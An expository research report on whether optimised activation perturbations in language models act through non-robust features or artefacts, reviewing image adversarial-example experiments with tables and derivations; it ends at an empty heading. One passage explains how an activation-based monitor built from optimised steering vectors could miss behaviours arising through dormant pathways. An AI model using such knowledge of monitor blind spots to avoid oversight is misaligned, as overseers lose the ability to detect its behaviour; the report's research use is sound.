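# Non-robust features as an account of adversarial activation perturbations

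## What activation perturbations are and what has to be explained

An activation perturbation is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a neural network's internal state as it processes an input. The input and the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. In a language model, the perturbation can change the topic or tone of the text that follows, or whether the model goes along with a request. Researchers use perturbations to control models and also to study them, reasoning that if a push in a certain direction changes the behaviour, the model must make some use of that direction.

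The reasoning is easiest to accept when the perturbation is derived from examples of the behaviour. But a computer search can also find perturbations that produce a behaviour without using examples, and some of these do not resemble any known representation of the corresponding concept. There are two accounts of why they work. One comes from research on image classifiers, where tiny changes to a picture can flip the label because the classifier relies on patterns that do predict the label but are easy to reverse. The rival account is that any system with thousands of dimensions and roughly linear parts will respond strongly to some well-chosen perturbation, which need not correspond to anything the system ordinarily uses in its computation.

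### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. In GPT-2-XL, for example, $d$ is 1,600. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, and natural activations are those that ordinary inputs produce when nobody intervenes.

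Almost all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the standard description of a transformer layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions. MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Each takes $h$ as input and adds its output to $h$. The running sum is called the residual stream, and at any layer it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

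To perturb an activation $h$, a researcher runs the model up to some layer, replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The vector $v$ sets the direction of the change and the number $\alpha$ sets its strength, with a negative $\alpha$ reversing the direction. When the aim is to shift the model towards a behaviour, $v$ is called a steering vector.

Adding $\alpha v$ affects the output in two ways. First, later layers only add to the stream, so $\alpha v$ remains part of the final sum. Second, those layers receive a different input, so their outputs change. The second effect matters a good deal here because it passes through every remaining nonlinear step, and examining $v$ alone may reveal nothing about the result.

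### Vectors from examples

The simplest way to get a steering vector is to compare a model's activations on two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run a model on "Love" and on "Hate", record the activations at one layer, and subtract the second set from the first. This cancels what the two prompts have in common and leaves roughly their difference in sentiment. Adding this vector to the model's activations makes its continuation of "I hate you because" affectionate.

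A single pair leaves a lot of noise, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[a_\ell(p, c_+) - a_\ell(p, c_-)\big].$$

Here $p$ is a multiple-choice question, $c_+$ is the answer letter that matches the behaviour of interest (such as flattering the user), $c_-$ is the other letter, and $a_\ell$ is the activation at the answer letter's position. Both members of a pair contain the same question, so subtracting their activations cancels its content. The result is a contrastive direction, which is the difference between mean activations on two sets of prompts that differ in one concept.

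Such a vector has a tie to the concept that nobody needs to test, because it follows from the subtraction. Write $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the two mean activations, so that $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. The dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how far an activation $h$ lies along $v$. On average, the two sets of examples differ in this measure by

$$(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\cdot v = v \cdot v = \lVert v \rVert^2,$$

which is positive unless $v$ is zero. Natural examples of the behaviour therefore lie further along $v$, on average, than natural examples of its opposite.

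The guarantee covers only the examples in the dataset, and it applies to any difference between the two groups, intended or not. If the flattering answer happened to be "A" most of the time, $v$ would also include the difference between the two letters. Only the way the examples are matched ties the direction to a concept. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses differences between randomly paired activations as a control, which are constructed the same way as contrastive directions but don't correspond to a concept. The subtraction also cannot show that the model uses the resulting direction.

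A vector's tie to a concept does not make the steered state natural either. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the activation that steering produces, and the proof covers contrastive vectors. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context length can receive only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are scattered points in a continuous space, and a shift by $v$ lands exactly on another of these points with probability zero. The proof assumes smooth nonlinearities and randomly drawn starting weights. A steered activation might still lie very close to a natural one. Because the theorem also applies to contrastive vectors, the fact that no prompt could produce exactly the steered state cannot be what sets the stranger vectors apart.

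### Vectors from search

A gradient search finds a perturbation $v$ without using examples. The researcher chooses an objective, a number that depends on the model's output or later activations, and starts from a random $v$. The search computes the rate at which the objective changes with each of the $d$ coordinates of $v$, moves every coordinate a little in the direction that helps, and repeats, often under a limit on the length of $v$. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The final $v$ is called an optimised perturbation.

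The objective can specify an exact output. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) searches for a perturbation to the activations of the first few tokens that makes the model continue with a text chosen beforehand, token for token. Any text can serve as the target, so the perturbation need not correspond to any concept.

It can also specify no output at all. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, look for a vector of fixed length $R$, added at an early layer, that changes the activations at some later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, with $F$ for the layers in between, the search is for

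$$\max_{\lVert v \rVert = R}\ \lVert F(h + v) - F(h) \rVert.$$

Different random starting points lead to different vectors. A person reads the steered text only afterwards, and names the behaviour if there is one.

Neither search uses $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$, so the quantity $(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\cdot v$ can take any value for an optimised perturbation, including zero. Experiments have to determine whether the vector is related to the concept.

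### The puzzle

Searches like Mack and Turner's have found vectors that make a small chat model answer in Python code, even though the prompt did not ask for a program and the objective did not involve programming.

When a user asks for a program, the model writes code for roughly the following reason. The activations represent the request, and later layers use that representation to raise the scores of tokens that begin a piece of code. A contrastive direction between requests for code and requests for prose should capture this representation. The optimised vector also makes the model write code, but nothing in the search ties the vector to that representation. It might trigger the same later computation in an unfamiliar way, or it might produce code through a computation that no request for code uses.

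A concept-free route is a perturbation that produces a behaviour while tests find no sign of the matching concept in the activations. Whether a perturbation qualifies depends heavily on the tests. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may have coherent, reusable concepts for which people have no word, and a test built around the human notion of "code" could miss one of these. Cosine similarity can also mislead. Two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in magnitude, so it is unsurprising for an optimised vector to be nearly perpendicular to the code direction. And if the vector is long, even a small cosine leaves a sizeable push along the code direction.

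### Candidate explanations

The vector may act through a non-robust feature. A useful feature is a function of the activation that correlates with the behaviour on natural data. It is non-robust when a small perturbation can cancel or reverse the correlation. For code, the feature could be a faint statistical pattern spread over hundreds of coordinates. It would combine information about layout, punctuation and document type, each weak evidence that code comes next. The model would have learned to rely on the pattern because it improves prediction. A gradient search would find this pattern, though people looking for "the code direction" would overlook it.

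Linear sensitivity requires no such pattern. If the later layers are close to linear, the change in an output score is approximately a sum of $d$ products, one per coordinate, and a search can choose the sign of each coordinate's change so that all the products have the same sign. Thousands of tiny changes then add up to a large one. Fort defends a related hypothesis based on the mismatch in dimension between activations and outputs. An attacker who controls a single token's activation, with 512 coordinates of 16 bits each, sets 8,192 bits, but picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes only about 16 bits. An effect that corresponds to no useful feature of natural data is called an artefact, or an adversarial bug in the literature on image attacks.

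Interference is a more specific possibility. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. A push along one direction therefore slightly shifts the readouts of features whose directions overlap with it. If a vector contains a little of many features unrelated to code, these small shifts might add up to a large change in the "code" readout. In that case, a readout the model ordinarily uses would be responding to a signal it does not ordinarily use.

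There may also be a dormant pathway, a connection that can change the output but carries no variation on natural inputs. Suppose the later weights would raise the scores of code tokens if a certain combination of coordinates became large, but no ordinary text makes it large. The connection would never have affected a prediction during training, so there would have been no pressure to remove it. A search that isn't restricted to natural activations can still find it.

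A single vector can combine several of these, because the search measures only the total effect. One part of $v$ might lie along a non-robust feature, another might exploit sensitivity in coordinates that carry no information about code, and a third might do nothing. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) formalises the last case. For small $\alpha$, the output scores change by approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ holds the rate of change of every output score with respect to every coordinate of the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect to this order, and behaviour alone cannot determine which of the two is "the" direction. $J$ differs from prompt to prompt, so a part that does nothing on one prompt may do something on another. Still, low overall similarity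 between two vectors is only weak evidence that their active parts differ.

### What turns on the answer

The question is whether a successful intervention is evidence about how the model ordinarily computes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish two claims in *Position*, a paper on causal claims about model internals. A steering experiment establishes that the distribution of outputs varies with $\alpha$ when $\alpha v$ is added, so $v$ can be used to influence the behaviour. "The model represents code along $v$" is a stronger claim, that $v$ corresponds to an internal variable the model uses in its own computation. A vector could steer the outputs by mixing several concepts or by exploiting a shortcut. The stronger claim therefore needs further evidence, such as success on other kinds of input, effects confined to the concept in question, and consistency with the rest of the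 model's computations.

Mack and Turner instead argue that a vector with an abnormally large effect for its length must be important, since later computations evidently use it, even if the direction is meaningful only on unusual inputs. It is reasonable to infer that later layers use the direction, because they do respond to it, but natural activations may never vary along it. The two accounts disagree mainly about whether they do. If they do, and the variation helps to predict code, the search has found part of the model's ordinary computation that contrastive methods missed. If natural activations don't vary along the direction, the search has shown what someone who can change the activations can make the model do.

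The difference matters for monitoring. Mack and Turner propose collecting many optimised vectors before a model goes into use and raising an alarm whenever its activations resemble one of them. Such a monitor could catch a behaviour that runs through an overlooked feature, because natural inputs would move the activations along the vector. If the vector instead works through a dormant pathway, the monitor would miss every occurrence of the behaviour, because ordinary inputs would produce it by some other route.

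## Image experiments: adversarial examples that carry predictive features and ones that do not

An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier give the wrong label. For images, the attacker finds this change with the same kind of gradient search that finds an optimised perturbation, but adjusts pixels instead of activations. A limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change usually keeps it too faint to see. An $L_\infty$ limit caps the change to each pixel value, so a limit of 8/255 allows at most 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. An $L_2$ limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated gradient steps and brings the image back within the limit after each one.

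Image classifiers take little compute to train, so researchers can alter a dataset, train a new network on it and test what the network has learned. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. The photographs fall into ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

### The 2019 definitions

The idea of a non-robust feature comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their definitions cover two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ from images to real numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. It might measure how furry the image is, or something for which people have no word. The feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

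$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho,$$

which means that $f$ tends to have the same sign as the label. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ in a set $\Delta(x)$ of allowed ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

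As a simple case, suppose each of $d$ pixels equals $\eta y$ plus independent noise of standard deviation 1, and let $f$ be the sum of the pixels divided by $\sqrt{d}$. (Rescaling $f$ to unit variance would not change any signs.) The average of $y \cdot f$ is $\eta\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who can shift every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the label reduces it to $(\eta - \varepsilon)\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 3{,}072$, $\eta = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the average falls from about 1.1 to about $-0.55$. Each pixel predicts the label only weakly, but together they predict it well, and a shift slightly larger than the signal in each pixel reverses the prediction on average.

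The attack in this example relies on linear sensitivity. It attacks a feature only because $\eta$ isn't zero, which means that natural images also vary along the attacked direction, and that this variation correlates with the label. If $\eta$ were zero and a network still gave weight to $f$, the same shift would change the output by the same amount, but it would be an artefact. A large effect from small changes is therefore consistent with both accounts.

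Standard training rewards any feature in proportion to how well it predicts the label, whether or not it is robust. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each image,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

and so penalises reliance on features that an attacker can reverse. Researchers score the result by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack.

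### Images rebuilt from a network's features

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They trained a network adversarially and, for each training image $x$ with label $y$, picked another training image at random. They then adjusted the second image's pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as $x$ in the network's last hidden layer:

$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert g(x_r) - g(x)\rVert_2,$$

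where $g$ maps an image to those activations. The finished image $x_r$ received the label $y$. Since the starting picture had nothing to do with $y$, the features that predict $y$ in the new image should mostly be those that the robust network uses. This is the "robustified" dataset. For comparison, the researchers built a non-robust dataset by the same procedure from a network with standard training. Its images still look like the random starting pictures, so to a person most of the labels seem wrong.

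They then trained ordinary networks on each dataset, with no adversarial training, and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
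| Standard, non-robust images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Three of the four rows used standard training, yet their robust accuracy at the smaller limit ranged from under 1% to 48%, so vulnerability depends partly on the data. Standard training on the robustified images still gave much less robustness than adversarial training, and that gap later became an objection.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

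The second experiment, relabel and retrain, tests the perturbations themselves. For each training image $x$ of class $y$, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class $t$, ran PGD on a network with standard training, using an $L_2$ limit of 0.5, until the network classified the image as $t$, and stored the perturbed image with the label $t$. For example, an image that still looks like a dog to a human could be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch only on these images and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

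In one version, $t$ was random, and the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. In the other, $t$ was always the next class in a fixed order, so that all the dogs, for example, received the same wrong label, and accuracy was 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad animal classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The new network was trained only on incorrectly labelled images, and the perturbations were the only systematic link between those images and the correct meaning of their labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain why the network's accuracy on clean photographs is evidence that the perturbations are not purely artefacts. If the original network had given weight to a quantity unrelated to the classes in natural photographs, an attack could raise that quantity for "cat" and lower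 it for "dog", and a new network would learn to use it. But the quantity would not help distinguish cats from dogs in clean photographs, so the new network would do no better than chance on them. It does far better, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also distinguish real cats from real dogs.

Robust features may account for part of the random-target result. A small perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the target class, and when nothing else predicts the label, a network can learn from even a weak signal. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the random-target images, and 6.8%, which is below chance, when trained on the fixed-target images.

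The fixed-target set avoids this problem because its robust features predict the wrong labels on clean images. Every image labelled "cat" visibly belongs to one other class, so a network that learned from visible content would give clean images of that class the shifted label "cat" and score close to zero. Ilyas and colleagues found that their network gave the shifted label on 16.2% of clean test images and the correct label on 43.7%. When they built the fixed-target set by attacking a robust network instead, the network trained on it gave the shifted label on 65.5% and the correct label on 5.8%. Attacks within the same limit seldom change a robust network's prediction, so these perturbations carried little that a new network could learn.

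Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. The random-target result nearly matches the original. The fixed-target result is ten points lower than the original but still more than three times chance, even though learning from the visible content of that training set would lead a model to wrong answers.

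Two theoretical papers also support the result. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* analyses networks with one hidden layer, trained on mutually orthogonal samples, and finds that even perturbations of a few pixels can contain enough class information to learn from. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) gives a proof for wide two-layer networks. Neither setting is close to the deep networks in the experiments, but the results show that learning from perturbations doesn't depend on a peculiarity of CIFAR-10.

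### Attacks built not to transfer

These results don't show that every adversarial example uses a predictive feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tried to make some that do not. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights should learn many of the same predictive features, so a perturbation that fools one but not the other has probably not altered those features much.

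Nakkiran trained a target network $f$ and ten others, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, with the same architecture and different starting weights. Ordinary PGD lowers only the target network's loss on the wrong label $t$. The modified attack lowers

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big],$$

and the second term keeps the other networks at the correct label $y$. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, the modified attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). But when Nakkiran tried the images on a freshly trained network that had played no part in the search, only 0.8% transferred, against 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

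Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images. The new network got 2.5% of clean images right and gave the shifted label to 75.9%. It had learned from the visible content and nothing else. Crawford and colleagues repeated this test as well, and added a random-target version:

| Images used for retraining (CIFAR-10) | Random targets | Fixed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% | 43.7% |
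| Ordinary attack, Crawford and colleagues | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Non-transferable attack, Crawford and colleagues | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The 11.3% is the more informative of the two low figures. In the fixed-target set, the visible content predicts the training label so well that a network might not learn a weak signal in the perturbations. With random targets, the visible content doesn't predict the label, so training should favor any class information in the perturbations, yet the network still scores barely above chance.

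Nakkiran's experiments with ordinary attacks also show that the result depends on the attack's settings. With the $L_\infty$ limit, the network trained on fixed-target attacks classified 23.7% of clean images correctly but gave 40.4% the shifted label, so it had learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues, using an $L_2$ attack, had found that the network learned more from the perturbations. Both found real signal in the perturbations, but the claim that networks prefer non-robust features to robust ones doesn't hold for every attack.

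Ilyas and colleagues accept the counterexample, since they had claimed only that predictive features cause some adversarial examples. They also point out that Nakkiran's attacks don't transfer between models and that models trained on the resulting images don't learn predictive features from them. Their own data had suggested that transfer and learning are linked. When they trained five architectures on their fixed-target images, the architectures that learned most were also the ones that the original attacks fooled most often.

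Nakkiran's images also help settle a separate dispute. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that relabelling and retraining is an indirect way of copying the old network. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, with its wrong labels and no perturbations. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% on the clean test set. The old network's mistakes evidently contain a good deal of information about what it learned, so perhaps the labels on adversarial images do too, and the perturbations need not carry real features.

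But Nakkiran's images also carry labels that agree with the old network's predictions, and a new network learns almost nothing useful from them, so agreement with the old network cannot be enough. A new network can learn something about clean images from the wrong labels only when the old network's predictions relied on patterns that clean images share. For example, if an ordinary network labels a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green, a new network trained on that label can learn to associate green with frogs.

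### A gap in the formal definition

Nakkiran also objected that the 2019 definition of a non-robust feature is so broad as to be empty. For any robust feature $f$, one can define $f'$ to equal $f$ on every natural image and take arbitrary values everywhere else. Then $f'$ is as useful as $f$ on natural data, but a tiny change that takes an image off the natural distribution can change $f'$ to any value. So $f'$ meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although nothing about the data makes it fragile.

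A related construction by Goh adds a robust, useful feature $r$ to a fragile quantity $u$ that is uncorrelated with the label. The sum $r + u$ predicts the label because of $r$, and an attacker can reverse it by changing $u$. The sum therefore fits the definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though the attack changes only $u$.

Relabelling and retraining can detect this case, as Ilyas and colleagues note. In a fixed-target set built by attacking $r + u$, the perturbations change $u$ to match the new label, while $r$ still matches the old class. A new network can learn from either, but it would fail on clean images, where $u$ is uninformative and $r$ leads to the shifted label. The networks in the experiment did not fail. The experiment therefore sets a stricter standard than the formula, because the attacked part of the feature must itself be predictive.

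Nakkiran also built a dataset in which no direction is fragile. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two classes even when an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, shifts of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to bend its decision boundary sharply around individual images, and the attacks exploited these bends.

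### Whether the features are real

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that relabelling and retraining uses supervised classification both to extract features and to test them. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in training images to control a classifier's answers. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

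They therefore trained networks on robust and non-robust datasets of the kind described above, using four methods: ordinary supervised learning; contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, in which it removes added noise. Only the first uses labels during the main training. They then fitted a linear classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. For supervised learning alone, the results of Ilyas and colleagues correspond to ratios of 0.854 and 0.823. Attacks similarly transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods,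 even when the architecture was the same.

The comparison with a backdoor does not quite fit, because a planted pattern is absent from ordinary test images. A network that had learned only such a pattern would fail on them, whereas networks trained on the relabelled images learned to classify unaltered photographs. The low ratio may also be partly due to how the images were made. Non-robust images look mostly like the unrelated pictures they were made from, and training without labels does little to make a network encode the faint pattern added to them, so the pattern could be lost even if it predicts the class well. Li and colleagues do show that non-robust features depend on what a network is trained to do, so a pattern that is useful to a classifier may be of no use to a network with another objective.

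### A measure of how far an attack changes shared features

Crawford and colleagues turned Nakkiran's idea into a score for individual attacks. They train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, each from different random starting weights, and average their predicted class probabilities to get $\tilde f$. For an image $x$ of class $y$ and an attacked version $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ that the original network assigns to class $t$, the score is

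$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)}{D_{y,t}}.$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. $D_{y,t}$ is its average value for pairs of clean images, one from class $y$ and one from class $t$. A score of 1 means that the attack changed the other four networks' outputs as much as replacing the image with a real one from the other class would. A score near 0 means that their outputs hardly changed, and Crawford and colleagues call such attacks adversarial bugs.

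The score relies on the assumption that networks with different starting weights learn the same predictive features. A predictive pattern that only the attacked network learned would look like a bug, and a quirk common to all networks of one architecture would look like a feature. Relabelling and retraining guards against the second mistake, since a shared quirk would not help a network classify clean images. Crawford and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for some architectures and datasets, particularly where accuracy varies a lot between training runs.

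A test with image augmentation supports the score without relying on other networks. The attacked network was trained on randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured versions of each picture, which encourages it to use features that survive such changes. Crawford and colleagues applied the same changes to images attacked with a limit of 16/255. The network still gave the target label to 95.1% of images from ordinary attacks. For attacks built not to transfer, it gave the target label to only 3.9% and the correct label to 85.7%. A perturbation that depends on the exact position of every pixel is unlikely to resemble anything in real photographs.

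### The robustness gap

The score is also relevant to a second objection from Li and colleagues, about the robustified images. They used AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks than PGD, on networks trained on these images, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 3.5% after supervised training and 0.2% after contrastive training. They argued that if robust features alone do not make a network robust, some of the vulnerability must come from the model rather than the data.

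Crawford and colleagues found the same gap. At 8/255, their adversarially trained network had 61.6% robust accuracy, while a network with standard training on robustified images had 2.0%. Only 6.4% of the successful attacks on the second network scored below 0.05, so most of them changed features that other networks share. This suggests that the gap is not mainly due to adversarial bugs, which robustified data might not protect against. The researchers then rebuilt a set of images from the second network's features, and the results looked much more like the non-robust dataset than the robustified one.

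They conclude that the robustified images already contained non-robust features. A robust feature can be a combination of many fragile ones, and a network with standard training can learn the fragile parts separately. This answers the objection but somewhat weakens the original experiment, which assumed that the procedure filters out non-robust features. The relabelled images are better evidence because they do not require a clean separation between robust and non-robust features.

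### How the mix changes with the size of the perturbation

Crawford and colleagues scored successful PGD attacks at four limits. They also scored attacks on a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for finding weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| $L_\infty$ limit | Robust accuracy, standard training | Successful attacks scoring below 0.05, standard training | Successful attacks scoring below 0.05, SAM |
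|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

At the smallest limit, 1/255, 51.4% of successful attacks made little use of shared features, compared with almost none at 8/255. Most attacks at 1/255 fail, however, so attacks of this kind make up roughly 15% of all test images at that limit, 30% at 3/255 and 10% at 5/255. They often succeed at limits too small to reverse a predictive feature.

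Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around attacked images in random directions and found that low-scoring and high-scoring attacks also differ in geometry. A low-scoring attack sits in a narrow dip, so a small further change in almost any direction undoes it. The loss around a high-scoring attack looks much like the loss around a natural image. The SAM results suggest that sharpness is part of the cause of low-scoring attacks, because training for flatness removed most of them. SAM did not make the shared features more robust. The average $L_2$ change needed to alter them was 0.38 with both standard training and SAM, compared with 1.61 with adversarial training. The fact that SAM suppresses only one kind of attack is good evidence that the two kinds have different causes, although Crawford and colleagues expect many attacks to be a mixture. There may also be other causes, and *Adversarial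 Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as an explanation.

The limits at which the mix changes depend on the network. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed digits, 22.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.05 at a limit of 3/255, and 0.6% did at 8/255. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the share was still 26.1% at 8/255 and fell to 2.3% only at 32/255.

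The mix also depends on the search method. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the bugs still exist at the larger limit. Ordinary PGD finds hardly any of them there because the gradient leads more strongly towards predictive features once those are within reach. Nakkiran's search, which penalised changes that other networks could detect, found non-transferable attacks for almost every image at 8/255. Both kinds of adversarial example therefore exist in images, and although the size of the perturbation strongly affects which kind an ordinary search returns, a low share of bugs among its results does not mean that few exist.

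## What a non-robust feature would be inside a model

In the image experiments, researchers could distinguish predictive perturbations from artefacts because "predicts the label on natural images" has an exact meaning. The same standard can apply inside a language model if a behaviour replaces the label and a natural activation replaces the image. The algebra is short, but the result means less than it does for images and does not establish whether the model uses the feature.

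### Usefulness and robustness along a direction

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) derives a formula for how much an attack weakens a linear feature of an image. The extension to activations below, including the worked examples, is original to this report.

Let $b = +1$ when the model shows a behaviour, such as writing code, and $b = -1$ when it does not, and suppose that the two are equally common. Let $h$ be a natural activation at some layer and $u$ a vector of length 1. Over natural activations, the projection $h \cdot u$ has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The standardised projection and its usefulness are

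$$f(h) = \frac{h\cdot u - m}{\sigma}, \qquad \rho = \mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,f(h)\,\big],$$

with the sign of $u$ chosen so that $\rho$ is positive. Here $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, so it is at most 1.

Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes $f$ by $\delta\cdot u/\sigma$, whatever $h$ is. Among perturbations of length up to $\varepsilon$, the most damaging is $\delta = -b\,\varepsilon\,u$, which lowers $b\,f$ by $\varepsilon/\sigma$. Therefore

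$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} b\,f(h+\delta)\Big] = \rho - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

The correlation reaches zero at $\varepsilon = \rho\sigma$ and reverses beyond that, so the feature is non-robust once the limit $\varepsilon$ reaches $\rho\sigma$.

Suppose two directions predict the behaviour equally well, both with $\rho = 0.8$, but natural activations vary little along the first ($\sigma = 0.5$) and widely along the second ($\sigma = 10$). A perturbation of length 0.4 cancels the first direction's correlation, while cancelling the second's takes a length of 8. If perturbations are limited to length 1, they can reduce the first correlation to $-1.2$ but the second only to 0.7.

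The threshold $\rho\sigma$ is half the gap between the average projections of activations with and without the behaviour:

$$(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\cdot u = 2\rho\sigma.$$

The unit vector that maximizes this gap points along $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, the contrastive direction. Subtracting one mean from the other therefore picks out the most robust linear feature and gives little weight to fragile ones.

Suppose the two directions above are perpendicular and their projections are independent once the behaviour is fixed. The contrastive vector has a component of 0.8 along the narrow direction and 16 along the wide one. The best linear predictor of the behaviour divides the gap along each direction by the variance that remains when the behaviour is fixed, so it gives the narrow direction 20 times as much weight per unit. If a model had learned this predictor, a search for the largest effect per unit of length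 would return a vector that points mostly along the narrow direction. Its cosine similarity with the contrastive vector would be about 0.1, although both vectors act on features that predict the behaviour. The non-robust account therefore predicts a low cosine.

Ilyas and colleagues describe the same mismatch for images. In their model of two Gaussian classes, the best classifier measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction, while the limit on the attacker's perturbation is a Euclidean length. They prove that, for a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in every direction.

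A narrow direction can predict well by combining many weak clues. When Goh split CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs into their principal components, the fragile components each predicted poorly, but adding them together with suitable signs gave a feature that was both useful and fragile. In activations, suppose 100 perpendicular directions have equal variance, each has a correlation of 0.1 with a behaviour, and they are independent once the behaviour is fixed. Their sum gives a direction that has a correlation of 0.71 with the behaviour, but someone who inspected the 100 directions one at a time would find only weak correlations.

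### What does not carry over from images

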